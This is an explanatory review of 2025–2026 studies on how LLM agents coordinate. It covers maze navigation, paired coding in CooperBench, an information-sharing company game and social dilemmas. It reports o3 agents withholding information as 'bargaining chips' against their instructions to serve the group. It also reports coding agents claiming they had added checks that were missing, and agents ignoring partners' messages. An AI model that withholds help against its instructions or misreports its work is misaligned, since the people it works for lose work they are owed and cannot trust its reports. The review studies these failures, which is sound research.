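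The first agent lists its cells as (row, column) without saying so. It correctly suggests moving right to (1,2), but it also wrongly lists (2,1), the cell below the start, as open when that cell is hidden on its map. The second agent uses (column, row), so it labels the wall it can see in column 1 and row 2 as (1,2). It replies that (1,2) is a wall and suggests moving down to (2,1) instead, since the first agent has said that cell is clear.

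The first agent accepts that (1,2) is a wall even though its own map shows a path there, apologises for the suggestion, and says that moving down is safe. The agents have now rejected the open cell and agreed to move into the wall.

The start and the goal, at (1,1) and (5,5), have the same coordinates in either system, so comparing them could not reveal the mix-up. A goal at row 5, column 4 would have revealed it immediately. The first agent could still have noticed a problem, because both maps show the same maze, and conflicting descriptions of a cell therefore mean that someone has misread or misdescribed something. Instead, it treated the contradiction as new information about the maze. A person would probably have asked what the partner meant by (1,2), which is the kind of repair that grounding depends on.

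Some models did make such repairs. In another conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash objected to a move by Grok 3 mini because its map showed a wall there. Grok 3 mini pointed out that Gemini had earlier listed the same cell as a path, and asked again. Gemini checked and admitted that it had misread its map, and the two continued. Grok 3 mini averaged 0.90 with a copy of itself, compared with 0.41 for the larger Grok 3.

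### The opening message

Davidson and colleagues also paired different models, and the result depended on which one spoke first. The table gives the scores for o3, a strong OpenAI reasoning model, and the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

| Speaks first | Speaks second | Average score | Mazes finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
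| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

Both agents must agree to every move, so o3 could have vetoed each bad suggestion in the mixed pairs. The mixed pairs still did worse than two copies of o3.

The order seems to matter because the second speaker tended to copy the first. When o3 began, it wrote out its map row by row, said where it was counting from, gave the position of the goal and asked about particular hidden cells. GPT-4.1 mini then used o3's coordinates and reported its own cells in the same form. When GPT-4.1 mini began, it said roughly where it was and proposed a move to the right. In reply, o3 still gave coordinates for the next cell or two, but it did not write out its whole map, and it planned only a step or so ahead.

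To test how much the opening message mattered, the researchers had o3 write it and then had two copies of GPT-4.1 mini continue the conversation. That one message raised the pair's score substantially, and the same happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The message supplied a clear way of describing the maze. It couldn't have supplied the route, because o3 had seen only half the maze at that point. The researchers also tried the reverse, letting two weak agents begin and bringing in o3 later. The longer the weak agents had already been talking, the less o3 helped.

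This experiment matters because the rest of the evidence on grounding is only correlational. Davidson and colleagues had models read 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings and record whether each agent had established the start and goal, shared its map and tried to merge the two maps. A pair earned one point for each of these steps that each agent took, plus up to two more for merging the maps at the outset. The grounding score is the total divided by the maximum of eight. A pair in which both agents establish the start and goal and share their maps, but never try to merge them, scores 4/8, or 0.5.

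Across the 53 pairings, the grounding score correlated with the maze score at 0.69. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, while those that went step by step averaged 0.47. But planning ahead did not measurably help pairs that had done no grounding, presumably because they were planning a route through cells they knew nothing about. At full grounding, planning ahead added an estimated 0.24 points.

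Strong models ground more and reason better, so this correlation could arise even if grounding had no effect. The researchers adjusted for model strength, but used ratings they had assigned themselves. The experiment with o3's opening message is more convincing because the same weak models did the remaining reasoning with and without that message.

Scores depended on more than the partner's ability. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each did worse with the other than with a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.48 with a copy of itself, but 0.86 when it followed Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two copies of Claude sometimes kept asking each other to confirm the last move instead of proposing the next one. At other times they split up to explore separately. The instructions did not clearly forbid this, but the grading could not handle it, so Claude's low score with itself is partly a grading problem.

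### Two programmers, one program

A maze task differs from most joint work because the maze stays the same while the agents talk about it, and everything either agent knows fits into one message. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) presents a test in which two agents change the same program at the same time.

Each agent gets one feature to add to a piece of open-source software. It works on its own copy of the code, can't see its partner's copy, and can send messages at any time, up to a total of 100 actions. The test then merges the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged program passes all the checks for both features. The 652 tasks come from 12 software libraries in four programming languages.

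The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines. The researchers confirmed that they are compatible by writing a joint solution for every set of features that passed all the checks. But in 77% of the tasks, the researchers' separate solutions to the two features conflict, so agents that ignore one another are likely to make conflicting changes. For comparison, a single agent attempted both features of each task.

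GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of the tasks as pairs, roughly half as often as they did alone. The paper's counts for each model give more precise figures:

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Share of solo successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
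| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

The abstract of *CooperBench* reports a 30% drop in success, averaged over models and tasks. This figure is not a success rate or the specific loss for GPT-5 or Claude. It also looks low compared with the totals for all five models, which fell 46%, from 1,039 successes with one agent to 558 with two.

Programming well alone did not prevent a model from doing worse with a partner. MiniMax-M2 did respectably alone but had the largest drop when paired. The weakest Qwen model's small drop means little, since it solved so few tasks alone. GPT-5, which had almost no trouble in the mazes, dropped 20 points on the programming tasks.

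Khatua and colleagues also tested larger groups on 46 tasks. Two agents succeeded 68.6% of the time, three agents 46.5% and four agents 30.0%. Some decline is expected if each added agent brings its own feature, because more features have to work. If each feature had the same independent chance of working, a 68.6% success rate for two agents would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates are lower, which suggests that agents in larger groups interfere with each other's work. But the tasks came from only three sets and were clearly much easier than average, so the exact rate of decline may not apply to other tasks.

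### Fewer clashes, no more successes

The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, divided about equally between plans, questions and progress reports. But when Khatua and colleagues switched messaging off, success rates hardly changed. GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 27.9% of the tasks with or without messaging.

Messages did reduce merge conflicts, which occur when two people change the same lines of code and the merging program can't resolve the difference. They didn't raise success, partly because of how the test merges code. If an ordinary merge doesn't produce a working program, the test tries keeping both agents' versions of the disputed lines. If that fails too, it uses a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. These repairs rescue many of the pairs that didn't talk. With only an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 13.9% of the tasks without messages and 20.4%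 with them, and Claude pairs in 12.3% and 16.7%. After the repairs, the advantage was gone. At least for these two models, talking would have helped more than the final scores suggest on a project where people had to resolve every conflict by hand.

The other problem was the content of the messages. To avoid a conflict, agents have to agree on who edits which lines, but to produce a working program they also have to agree on what the code should do. Khatua and colleagues illustrate the difference with a function in Jinja, a library for filling in templates. The function sorts items into groups, such as users by city. One agent had to add a setting for whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same city, which they should by default. The other had to add a setting that lists the groups in reverse order. Both settings belong in the same few lines at the top of the function.

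The two agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about line numbers and who would edit what. To avoid a conflict, the second agent added both settings. It then reported that "CA" and "ca" would count as different by default. The first agent had been asked to build the opposite default, which it had earlier described correctly. Neither agent noticed the contradiction, and the pair failed.

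The agents' instructions may have encouraged this. Khatua and colleagues told each agent to prevent merge conflicts, give exact file paths and line numbers, and divide files into sections that didn't overlap. They also asked agents to share their approach early, but wrote much less about agreeing on how the finished code should behave. The two agents in the Jinja case were therefore partly following instructions when they wrote so much about line numbers. The researchers arrived at these instructions by trying several versions and fixing the failures they saw, and they report that rewording brought only small gains. Their revisions were aimed mostly at conflicts, though, so instructions focused on the code's behaviour might do better.

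Merge conflicts were also less common when an agent's first message contained a plan, occurring in 29.4% of those runs compared with 51.5% of the others. The difference was significant at seven of eight difficulty levels. In runs without conflicts, agents sent about two plans for every question, compared with 1.3 in runs with conflicts, and mentioned specific line numbers more often. Khatua and colleagues interpret frequent questions as a sign that agents are already confused.

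The pairs that began with a plan may simply have been better organised, since nobody assigned pairs at random to do so. The maze results give some support for a causal effect, because the researchers changed the opening message themselves and the scores rose. Even so, a plan about who edits which lines can prevent conflicting edits without making the merged program work.

### What went wrong in fifty failures

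Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. In 42% of them, one agent had said clearly what it was doing and its partner carried on as if that agent had said nothing. In one case, an agent said it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said exactly where it would put its own code. The first agent then wrote its changes as though the partner's code would not exist.

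In 32% of cases, an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged program. The other agent had relied on the report and could not test it because it was working on a separate copy.

The remaining 26% were breakdowns in the conversation. For example, an agent asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and never got an answer, so each agent continued on its own assumptions.

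These percentages represent 21, 16 and 13 cases out of only 50 runs, too few to be sure of the order. The categories also depend on judgement. Ignoring an announcement and ignoring a question fall under different causes, though in both cases the partner failed to take in a message. The cases do show that a clear statement is often not enough, because in the largest group one agent sent the information and its partner didn't use it.

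These broken promises also differ from those in social dilemmas. An agent gains by defecting in the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but when an agent forgets to add a check, both sides fail. Nothing here suggests ill will, though finding out whether agents withhold help they could easily give requires a different kind of test.

Khatua and colleagues suspect that agents disregard what their partners tell them partly because of ordinary training. Developers train models to be cautious about claims they can't verify, which makes sense when a user might be trying to mislead them. But an agent working on a separate copy of the code has to rely on its partner's word. The researchers did not test this explanation, and it fits poorly with the Grok 3 conversation, where an agent believed its partner over its own map.

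The successful runs included some better habits, though these were rare. Some pairs explicitly confirmed who would do what, rather than relying on one agent's announcement. Others agreed on exact ranges of lines. The most effective negotiators offered two complete plans, each specifying what both agents would do, so the partner only had to choose.

### Was it the isolation?

Neither isolation nor a lack of programming skill can fully explain the agents' failures in this experiment. The agents could only exchange messages, whereas programmers working on separate copies can usually look at each other's code. But in a revised version of the paper, presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved about three in ten. However well the developers would have done alone, splitting the work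 can have lowered their success rate by at most ten percentage points. And even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed as pairs about half the time.

But later runs suggest that isolation is much harder on agents than on people. The January experiment used OpenHands, agent software that its makers hadn't designed for teamwork. In May 2026, the CooperBench (2026) project ran the full set of tasks again with a newer model, GPT-5.5, and with Codex, OpenAI's coding software. This time the two agents could also exchange code through a shared repository. On 50 of the tasks, CooperBench also tested pairs that could not share code, and also a simpler program called mini-SWE-agent.

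| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | Full set, Codex | 50 tasks, Codex | 50 tasks, mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56% | 51% | 56% |
| Pair without shared code | not run | 27% | not run |
| Pair with shared code | 51% | 56% | 42% |
| Lead and member | 61% | 62% | 58% |

The gap between one agent and a pair shrank from 20 points with GPT-5 in January to about 5 with GPT-5.5 in May, and the remaining 5 points could be due to chance. Most of the improvement seems to have come from letting the agents see each other's work, since the January pairs couldn't share code. When GPT-5.5 pairs couldn't either, they succeeded in 27% of the tasks, against 51% for one agent. They lost nearly half of the solo success rate, much as GPT-5 had, which suggests that the newer model was not much better at coordinating through messages. However, this comparison rests on about 50 tasks, and the software and the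 rules for merging had changed since January. The runs stop at GPT-5.5, so how the leading models of late 2026 would do is unknown.

The software around a model also affects how well pairs score. With the same model and the same 50 tasks, pairs that shared code scored 56% with Codex and 42% with mini-SWE-agent. Some of that difference is noise, since in another Codex run on the same tasks, pairs scored 50% and a single agent scored 54%.

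Sharing code also introduced a new way to fail. In 32% of the pairs on the full set, both agents submitted identical changes. They had copied so much of each other's work that both solved the same feature and lost the other. The May test also had a harsher rule than January's for conflicting changes. It kept only the first agent's work, which was bound to fail because it lacked the second feature.

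### Putting one agent in charge

Companies that run several agents often have a coordinator assign the work, but the pairs in both experiments worked without one. The "lead and member" row in the table is for a team that had a coordinator. The lead and the member each build a feature, using a shared task list and shared notes, and then the lead combines the two features and tests the result. On the full set, this team beat a single agent by about 5 points.

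The shared notes seem to have mattered most. On the 50-task subset, the team's success rate fell from 62% to 33% without the notes and to 42% without the task list. Removing a formal system of requests and replies did no harm and may have helped.

The lead made its main contribution after the member had finished. In the typical task, it worked alone for another 2 minutes 12 seconds, integrating the member's code with its own and rerunning the tests. The team therefore took longer than a single agent, at a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds. The team's success depended on one agent bringing all the code together, which is a sensible way to organise the work but doesn't show that two equals can coordinate by talking.

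The comparison that matters depends on how people will use the agents. A company that controls both agents can put one in charge, so it should look at the team's score. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with agents from different organisations, which may share no software and have nobody with the authority to appoint a lead. The score for pairs of equals is more relevant to those agents, although most pairs tested so far have been two copies of one model.

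*CooperAgents* (June 2026), a follow-up by the CooperBench project, had GPT-5.5 agents take turns, each starting from the code the last had finished. On 14 tasks with heavily overlapping features, they succeeded five times, the same as a single agent. Usually, they failed because the second agent broke the first agent's feature while adding its own. The project then had each agent leave a small test of its feature, which the next agent had to run and keep passing. Successes rose to eight, and in all three additional cases the first feature now survived.

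The partner can run a test of this kind to see whether the feature works, so it doesn't have to believe a report. The promises in January's failed runs could not be checked this way. Khatua and colleagues had called for commitments that a partner can check, and Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* also lists them among its remedies. The result is small and comes from a single run. On two other sets of tasks, where there was less of this damage to prevent, using the tests reduced the agents' successes by one in each set.

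Agents that worked at the same time did worse on the same 14 tasks, with two successes, or three when they also left tests for each other. The project then checked 28 tasks for features that a single agent had built correctly but a team had broken. It found them in seven tasks when the agents worked in parallel and in none when they took turns. The agents had to take turns in the mazes from the start, and nothing in a maze changed between messages. This may be why GPT-5 solved the mazes almost perfectly with a partner but did much worse when its partner was rewriting the same program out of sight.

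## Do agents help each other when helping is free?

When a pair of programming agents fails in CooperBench, it is hard to tell whether one of them could have helped and chose not to, because each has a difficult job of its own. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave agents the easier job of passing on facts they already hold. Unlike helping in a social dilemma, this does not reduce the helper's own payoff. It does not increase it either, but the researchers told every agent to work for the group, so an agent that follows its instructions should always help. Several models still did badly. Yadav and colleagues conclude that some of them withheld help on purpose, and their evidence for this is much stronger for OpenAI's o3 than for the smaller o3-mini.

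### Ten agents and a hundred facts

Ten copies of one model play employees of a company for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with a different set drawn from 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales. Each agent has two tasks at a time, and each task needs four particular pieces. Submitting a finished task earns the agent $10,000, and a new task replaces it.

On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit tasks as often as it likes. A public directory shows which agents hold which pieces. An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy. An agent can also send a false value, which halves what the recipient earns from the task, while the sender loses nothing. The agents are instructed to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate to do so.

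An agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits, so sending a piece to another agent doesn't change the sender's earnings. The group's revenue is the sum of all ten agents' earnings, so sending a piece that another agent needs can raise it but not lower it.

An agent that relies on asking can finish its two tasks every two rounds. It asks for the missing pieces in one round, has them by its turn in the next, and submits. Twenty rounds allow ten such cycles:

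10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 cycles = 200 tasks

A simple program that always asked, answered and submitted averaged 204, because agents sometimes already held what a new task needed. Yadav and colleagues treat this as the ceiling, but the rules allow a higher score. Agents may send pieces that nobody has requested, so all ten could send everything they hold to everyone in the first round. Each could then submit two tasks in each of the 19 later rounds, for a total of 10 × 2 × 19 = 380. The percentages below therefore compare the models with this program, not with the best possible play.

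### Asking and answering

Yadav and colleagues ran eight models from 2025, five times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 161 tasks, or 79% of the ceiling. More surprisingly, o3-mini reached 50% while o3, the more capable model, reached only 17%.

Across the eight models, the share of the ceiling barely correlated (0.16) with ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so capability may still make a difference. But the result does show that a capable model can do very badly at a simple shared job.

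A low total could mean that agents didn't ask, didn't answer or didn't submit. To separate unwillingness from inability, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. With automated requests, the system asks for every missing piece on each agent's behalf and the agents decide whether to answer, so a model that still scores badly seems unwilling to share. With automated replies, the system truthfully answers every request and the agents only have to ask and submit, so a low score suggests inability.

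| Share of ceiling | Nothing automated | Automated requests | Automated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

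Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest case of inability. It shared readily when the system made the requests, but did poorly whenever it had to make them itself. Three OpenAI models, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, show the opposite pattern. They scored above 90% when replies to their requests were guaranteed, and below 20% when they only had to reply to others and submit. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to withholding. In a lay summary on the ICML 2026 page for *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, they write that many of the models "refused" to help.

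### Unwilling or overloaded?

With nothing automated, o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests. Automating the requests left it with one less task and should have helped, but its output fell by two-thirds. If o3-mini simply tended not to share, it should have shared little in both versions.

o3-mini may have had too many requests to handle. At the start, an agent lacks about seven of the eight pieces its two tasks need, so with automated requests each agent is asked for about seven pieces in the first round. The system repeats requests for missing pieces every round. An average o3-mini run has roughly 450 messages with nothing automated and roughly 800 with automated requests, estimated by multiplying tasks by messages per task.

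The share of requests that o3-mini agents answered fell to 76.5%, and the share of tasks they submitted when they had all the pieces fell from 95.4% to 60.7%. Submitting a task benefits both the agent and the group, so unwillingness to help others can't explain the drop in submissions. The agents seem to have lost track of what they had.

The unsubmitted tasks account for only part of the loss. o3-mini submitted about 35 tasks per run, which implies that about 58 were ready, only 28% of the ceiling. Most of the missing tasks never got all their pieces, which can happen even if a model doesn't refuse often, because one missing piece blocks a task. If a task needs four pieces and each independently has a 94.6% chance of arriving, all four arrive 80% of the time, but only 34% of the time if that chance drops to 76.5%. The calculation ignores repeated requests, but it shows how a moderate fall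 in answering, whether from reluctance or oversight, can greatly reduce output.

Overload doesn't explain all the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash coped well with the same automated requests, though it is far from the strongest model in the group. GPT-5-mini answered a larger share of requests when they were automated (65%, compared with 45%), yet its output halved. o3 did about equally badly in both versions, answering around 60% of requests in each, so the automated requests can't explain its poor performance. Varying only the number of requests per turn would be a better test of overload.

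The answering rates are uncertain. An appendix gives o3-mini's rate with nothing automated as 70.5% rather than 94.6%, apparently for the same runs, since the task totals are identical. If the lower figure is right, automating the requests did not reduce answering at all. The appendix also reports lower answering rates in groups of 20 agents, but these are no evidence about overload. All nine are 85% of the corresponding rate for ten agents, to within rounding, even for the program that always answers, and separate measurements would be very unlikely to come out that way.

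### What the agents wrote

Agents also had to explain their strategy each round in "private thoughts". Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for phrases about withholding information, keeping leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's entries and 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, but in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", and a GPT-5-mini agent proposed a direct swap, although nothing in the game has a price. A Gemini agent planned to answer its colleagues first to build goodwill.

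For o3-mini, the figure was only 0.1%, even though it also did poorly in the runs behind this analysis, averaging 27 tasks. Its agents wrote almost nothing about withholding, which contradicts the claim that they failed deliberately and fits better with agents that missed requests or lost track of them.

The evidence on o3 is stronger but still indirect. A word search can't distinguish seeking "leverage" over a colleague from planning to "leverage" sales data. The response format also put the actions before the thoughts, so the thoughts may be justifications written after the choice, as Yadav and colleagues acknowledge.

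One of the paper's examples suggests that an agent misunderstood the rules. An o3 agent wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." It would have retained the information anyway, because senders keep a copy. But the instructions printed in the paper use the word "transfer" and don't mention the copy. Agents could have worked this out after their first transfer, since they see a list of what they hold every round. Even so, some may not have known that helping was free, and held back because they thought they would lose the information they sent.

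### A procedure, a bonus and a hidden scoreboard

The researchers then tried three changes, one at a time:

- **Explicit instructions.** Agents were to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit tasks as soon as they could.
- **A bonus.** The sender earned $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task.
- **Less information.** Agents no longer saw each other's earnings, public system notices or their own earlier private thoughts.

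| Tasks per run | No change | Explicit instructions | Bonus | Less information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

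Yadav and colleagues argue that instructions help models that lack competence, while a bonus helps models that lack willingness. o3 fits this well, since the bonus nearly tripled its output, though only to half the ceiling. But the share of requests it answered rose only from 60% to 69%, while the share of ready tasks it submitted rose from 45% to 77%. The bonus didn't reward submitting, so it must have changed more than o3's willingness to share.

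The other models fit less well. The automation test put GPT-5-mini among the unwilling models, but it gained more from the instructions than from the bonus, and the researchers describe it as limited by competence when they discuss this gain. The gain doesn't show whether the problem was willingness or competence, because the instructions tell agents to send information as well as how to ask for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the clearest trouble asking, yet it gained only 13 tasks from the instructions, which could be due to chance.

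The effects of hiding information are also hard to interpret. Yadav and colleagues suggest that seeing others' earnings makes some agents competitive. But the change also removed the notices and the agents' earlier thoughts, so the agents had less to read, and o3-mini's improvement could be further evidence of overload. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on average with less information, but its results varied so much between runs that the drop may be noise.

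For someone running a team of agents, explicit instructions seem the best of the three to try first. They raised the average for all eight models, although only slightly for the two strongest.

### Beyond these eight models

With only five runs per model, some results are unstable. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 76 tasks in 10 rounds but only 94 in 20, although doubling the rounds should have allowed about twice the work. The contrast between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is more reliable. In runs of 10, 20 and 30 rounds, o3 averaged at most about a quarter of the ceiling, while Gemini averaged at least three-quarters.

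Every group also consisted of ten copies of one model, which can make a bad habit worse. For example, an o3 agent that waits to receive something before sending anything will get stuck if the other nine are waiting too. The same agent might do much better in a group with Gemini agents, which tend to answer first. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with mixed groups or newer models.

Related studies suggest that capability often helps agents work together. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared how 11 models scored alone and in teams on 32 kinds of puzzle. The gap shrank steadily as models became more capable, and the weakest lost about half of their solo score when working in a team. However, the two agents in these puzzles share one answer and one score, so neither can get ahead by ignoring its partner's requests. Yadav and colleagues gave each agent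 its own tasks and displayed its earnings next to everyone else's, which may be why o3 bargained.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports a weaker link, with size and capability only partly explaining how cooperative 41 models were in economic games. Models that coordinated on high effort in these games also produced more accurate scientific reports when working in teams.

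The nearest test of newer models comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Groups of four Claude agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while the facts showing that the other was better were each known to only one agent. Nobody was told which facts to ask for, so agents had to volunteer what they knew and persuade the rest. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups running the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance.

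## Does talking help when agents' interests conflict?

When interests conflict, an agent may gain by misleading its partner, so even a clear message can be worthless. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that talking helps a great deal when agents gain by cooperating and only need reassurance that the others will too. It helps less when each agent gains by defecting whatever the others do, and in one experiment it left all the agents worse off. Agents with this incentive to defect cooperated more when the rules of the game lowered the payoff from defecting.

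### One word before the hunt

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four agents play three rounds of a stag hunt. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare, the hare hunters get 3 points each and the stag hunters get nothing. The agents chose in silence in one version, while in the other each agent first broadcast a single word to the group.

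When the agents ran on four different models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3), the cooperation rate was 0% in silence and 96.7% with the one-word messages. In groups of two pairs, with each pair from a single model family, the rate rose from 52.2% in silence to 100% with messages. The agents soon settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Words like "together" worked less well because they did not name an action.

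The stag hunt is the game where talk can help most easily. With these payoffs, an agent should hunt the stag only if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will join in. If it thinks each of them is 50% likely to join, the chance of all three joining is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Hunting the stag then earns 1.25 points on average, while hunting the hare always earns 3. The stag is the better choice only if each of the others is more than about 67% likely to join.

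The word "stag" can give the agents that confidence. As in the two-player stag hunt described earlier, an agent that plans to hunt hare gains nothing by sending "stag", so the agents only had to believe one another.

The instructions may also have helped. In the version with messages, each agent was told to send a word that would help it coordinate with the others, and the silent version had no such hint. The paper does not report how many stag hunts the percentages are based on.

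### More contributions, lower payoffs

Madmoun and Lahlou also tried one-word messages in a public goods game, which is a social dilemma. Each of four agents gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put in a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. Each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every agent, including the giver, who loses 0.6. Over ten rounds, each agent ends up with 200 tokens if nobody contributes and 320 if everyone contributes everything. After each round, agents can also spend tokens to punish one another, and each token spent takes three from its target.

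The messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. Both payoffs are below the 200 tokens agents would have had if they had all kept their money and left each other alone. The attainable share was about −0.13 without messages and −0.60 with them.

Punishment accounts for the difference, so a tester who looked only at contributions would have missed it and concluded that talking worked. If the percentages are shares of the agents' tokens, contributions alone should have left each agent with about 258 tokens without messages and 285 with them. Punishing and being punished must then have taken about 73 tokens from each agent without messages and 158 with them. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents that signalled cooperative intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment.

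They then raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 4, and messages raised contributions from 55% to 100%. They read this as evidence that talk works when the incentives reward mutual cooperation. But with four players, a multiplier of 4 returns exactly one token to the contributor for each token contributed, so a player loses nothing by contributing and the game is no longer a social dilemma. The payoffs reported for this version are also inconsistent with full contributions, which would earn each agent 800 tokens over ten rounds, not the 480 in the paper.

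OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-preview also went from 0% cooperation to 100% in this version. The 0% is the odder result, because these agents withheld tokens they could have given away without losing anything.

### Lessons in pessimism

The same researchers tested whether agents could learn to cooperate by playing simpler games first. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote a lesson of two or three sentences, which went at the top of the agents' instructions for the next game. This "training" did not change the models. The full sequence was a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a four-player one, a short public goods game, and finally the ten-round public goods game with punishment.

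Agents did worse the more of this training they had. Those that went straight to the final game averaged 211.7 tokens, compared with 199.0 after one similar game, 182.0 after all three earlier games in random order, and 153.6 after all three in the planned order.

Defecting made sense in the early games because they lasted only a few rounds, but the lessons presented it as general advice. One lesson was to use "preemptive defection from round 1". Agents then followed this advice in the longer game, where cooperation had a better chance. Madmoun and Lahlou call this "learned pessimism" and found it in 62% of the reasoning they sampled from the full sequence.

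The researchers also repeated the sequence with bland advice, such as to consider the options carefully, in place of Claude's lessons. The average payoff rose to 251.1 tokens, higher than that of agents with no training. Claude's lessons, rather than the experience of playing the earlier games, had therefore lowered the payoff. A sequence that began with stag hunts might have produced more hopeful lessons, but the researchers did not try one.

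Small differences between these averages mean little. The final game without lessons or messages is the same as the silent game in the messaging experiment, yet the average was 212 tokens in one set of runs and 184 in the other.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, ICML) does not test cheap talk, because defecting remains the dominant action however much the players talk. It instead compares four mechanisms, which are additions to a game that give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

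They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning, which they count as two models. The agents played four social dilemmas:

- **The Prisoner's Dilemma.**
- **A public goods game** with three players and a multiplier of 1.5.
- **The Traveller's Dilemma**, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each therefore gains by slightly undercutting the other, until both charge 2.
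- **A trust game**, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds. The second player always earns more by keeping them, so the first has no reason to invest.

When the agents played each game once with no mechanism, the five newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

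The mechanisms are easiest to follow in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

**Repetition.** The same two agents play repeatedly. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, so neither can plan to defect in the last one. Suppose an agent cooperates until its partner defects, and defects from then on. The partner can gain 1 point by defecting now, since it gets 3 instead of 2, but it then loses 1 point in every later round, and there are on average 0.8/0.2 = 4 of those. The agents see only the last three rounds, but even if retaliation lasts at most three rounds, the defector loses an expected 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points, which is more than it gained.

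**Reputation.** Agents meet a different partner each round and can see how that partner has played recently. The payoff calculation is the same as when two agents play repeatedly, provided that later partners refuse to cooperate with a known defector. But an agent that punishes a defector gets a defection on its own record. A fuller history therefore also shows how the partner's earlier opponents had behaved, so agents can tell punishment from exploitation.

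An agent can hand its move to a mediator that follows a published rule. A good rule is to cooperate if both agents delegate and to defect if only one does. If the partner delegates, an agent gets 2 points by delegating and at most 1 by acting alone. If the partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects on the agent's behalf, which is the agent's best move. So an agent never does worse by delegating. A mediator that cooperated even when only one agent delegated would be useless, because the other agent could exploit it.

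**A contract.** The agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does, and the contract takes effect only if all of them sign. Suppose it requires anyone who defects to pay the other player 2 points. The payoffs, with A's first, become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| A defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

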